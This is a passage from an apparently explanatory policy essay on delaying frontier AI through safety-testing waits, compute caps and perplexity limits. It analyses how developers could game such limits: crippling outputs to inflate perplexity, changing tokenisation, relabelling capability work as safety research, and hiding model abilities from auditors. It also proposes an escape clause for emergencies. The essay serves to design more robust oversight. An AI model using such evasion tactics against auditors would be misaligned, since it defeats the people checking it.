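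The delays are still short compared with the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, which he argued could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Even if all research stopped during every 14-day wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

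The estimates of 126 days and 3.5 to 5 months agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's model. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, withholding the newest AI from researchers would delay progress less.

Gan's equations can be used to partly check the estimated effect of the compute cap. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so a cut from 64% to 15% would slow research to 48% of its previous pace. Because total compute keeps growing, the 18-month period would lengthen by only about nine months. That is not far from Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, though Gan also took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project.

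### How can a company game a clear limit?

A precise number shows everyone where the limit is, including companies that want to get around it. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for perplexity. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would appear to be a terrible model and satisfy any perplexity limit.

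An auditor would notice that, but a developer could be subtler. Suppose a model gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance each time, and the limit forbids a perplexity below 9. The developer could make the model give the correct piece a one-in-a-million chance 1% of the time. Its perplexity would rise from 8 to 9, although it would predict the other 99% of the text as well as before.

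A developer could also raise its model's perplexity by dividing the text into longer pieces. If each piece were twice as long and the model predicted the same text equally well, its perplexity would rise from 8 to 64. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could also train its models to do something other than predict the next piece. They think auditors should read the training code and data, and try to draw out abilities the developer has hidden.

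A developer could also honestly keep to the limit and still make its models more capable after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that later training could turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

The obvious way to evade a compute cap is to relabel research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. That makes relabelling harder, but it also means some useful safety research must fit within the same 15%. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than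 the cap allows.

Tech Trenches similarly objects to Anthropic's 14-day wait because Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A company could also begin the wait with an early version of a model and improve it before the wait ends. Amodei's proposed law may allow a developer to release a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait.

Companies may also move closer to a limit when they can see exactly where it is. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned from experience and copied profitable rivals. The share of firms that stayed just inside the limit rose from 36.7% under a vague rule to 41.1% under a clear one, and harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale.

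Updating the rule after harm occurred reduced harm only slightly, to 0.194, and 40.9% of firms still stayed just inside the limit. Combining random variation in audits with a check on actual harm reduced that share to 38.0% and harm to 0.177, without more audits. Most of the improvement came from the check on harm. The simulation uses assumed costs and benefits for each strategy, not measurements from a real industry, so it shows only that gaming of this kind could happen. A check on harm would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, although near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face could serve a similar purpose.

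Vaguer requirements are not necessarily harder to game. Mowshowitz does not see how a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because an auditor at least has a number to check.

### An escape clause for a waiting period

Even a well-designed wait could be harmful in an emergency. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that offers one solution. A developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. Until the wait is over, the developer may use that version only for safety tests. The rule covers models substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait, so the threshold rises as models improve. The wait could begin at 10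 days and later increase to 90.

The escape clause lets the auditor release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards body then confirms or revokes the decision. OpenAI's escape clause is weaker in this respect, because OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions apply. Suppose the wait is 60 days, and on day 20 criminals use a stolen model to attack hospital networks. The terms of the clause could be:

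- **Who may invoke it:** the developer or a government cyber agency may ask, but only the auditor can agree.
- **Evidence:** records show that the attack is under way, tests show that the new model can stop it and older ones cannot, and the safety tests so far have found no serious problem.
- **Cost:** the developer must publish the request, and each day of early use adds two days to the wait for every other purpose.
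- **How it lapses:** permission ends when the attack stops or after five days, whichever comes first, and an extension requires new evidence.

Five days of early use would extend the wait from 60 days to 70. If each extra day costs the developer $10 million, the extension costs $100 million, which may be too much. If the attack would do $1 billion of damage but the developer would bear only 5% of it, or $50 million, the developer would lose money by asking for permission to help.

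The standards body could solve this by cancelling the extra ten days whenever it confirms that the emergency was real. Suppose it confirms 90% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones. A request in a real emergency would then cost the developer $10 million on average, so it would ask. A false request would cost $80 million on average, more than the roughly $50 million the developer would gain even if it secretly used all five days for capability research. False requests would become profitable if the standards body wrongly confirmed more than half of them.
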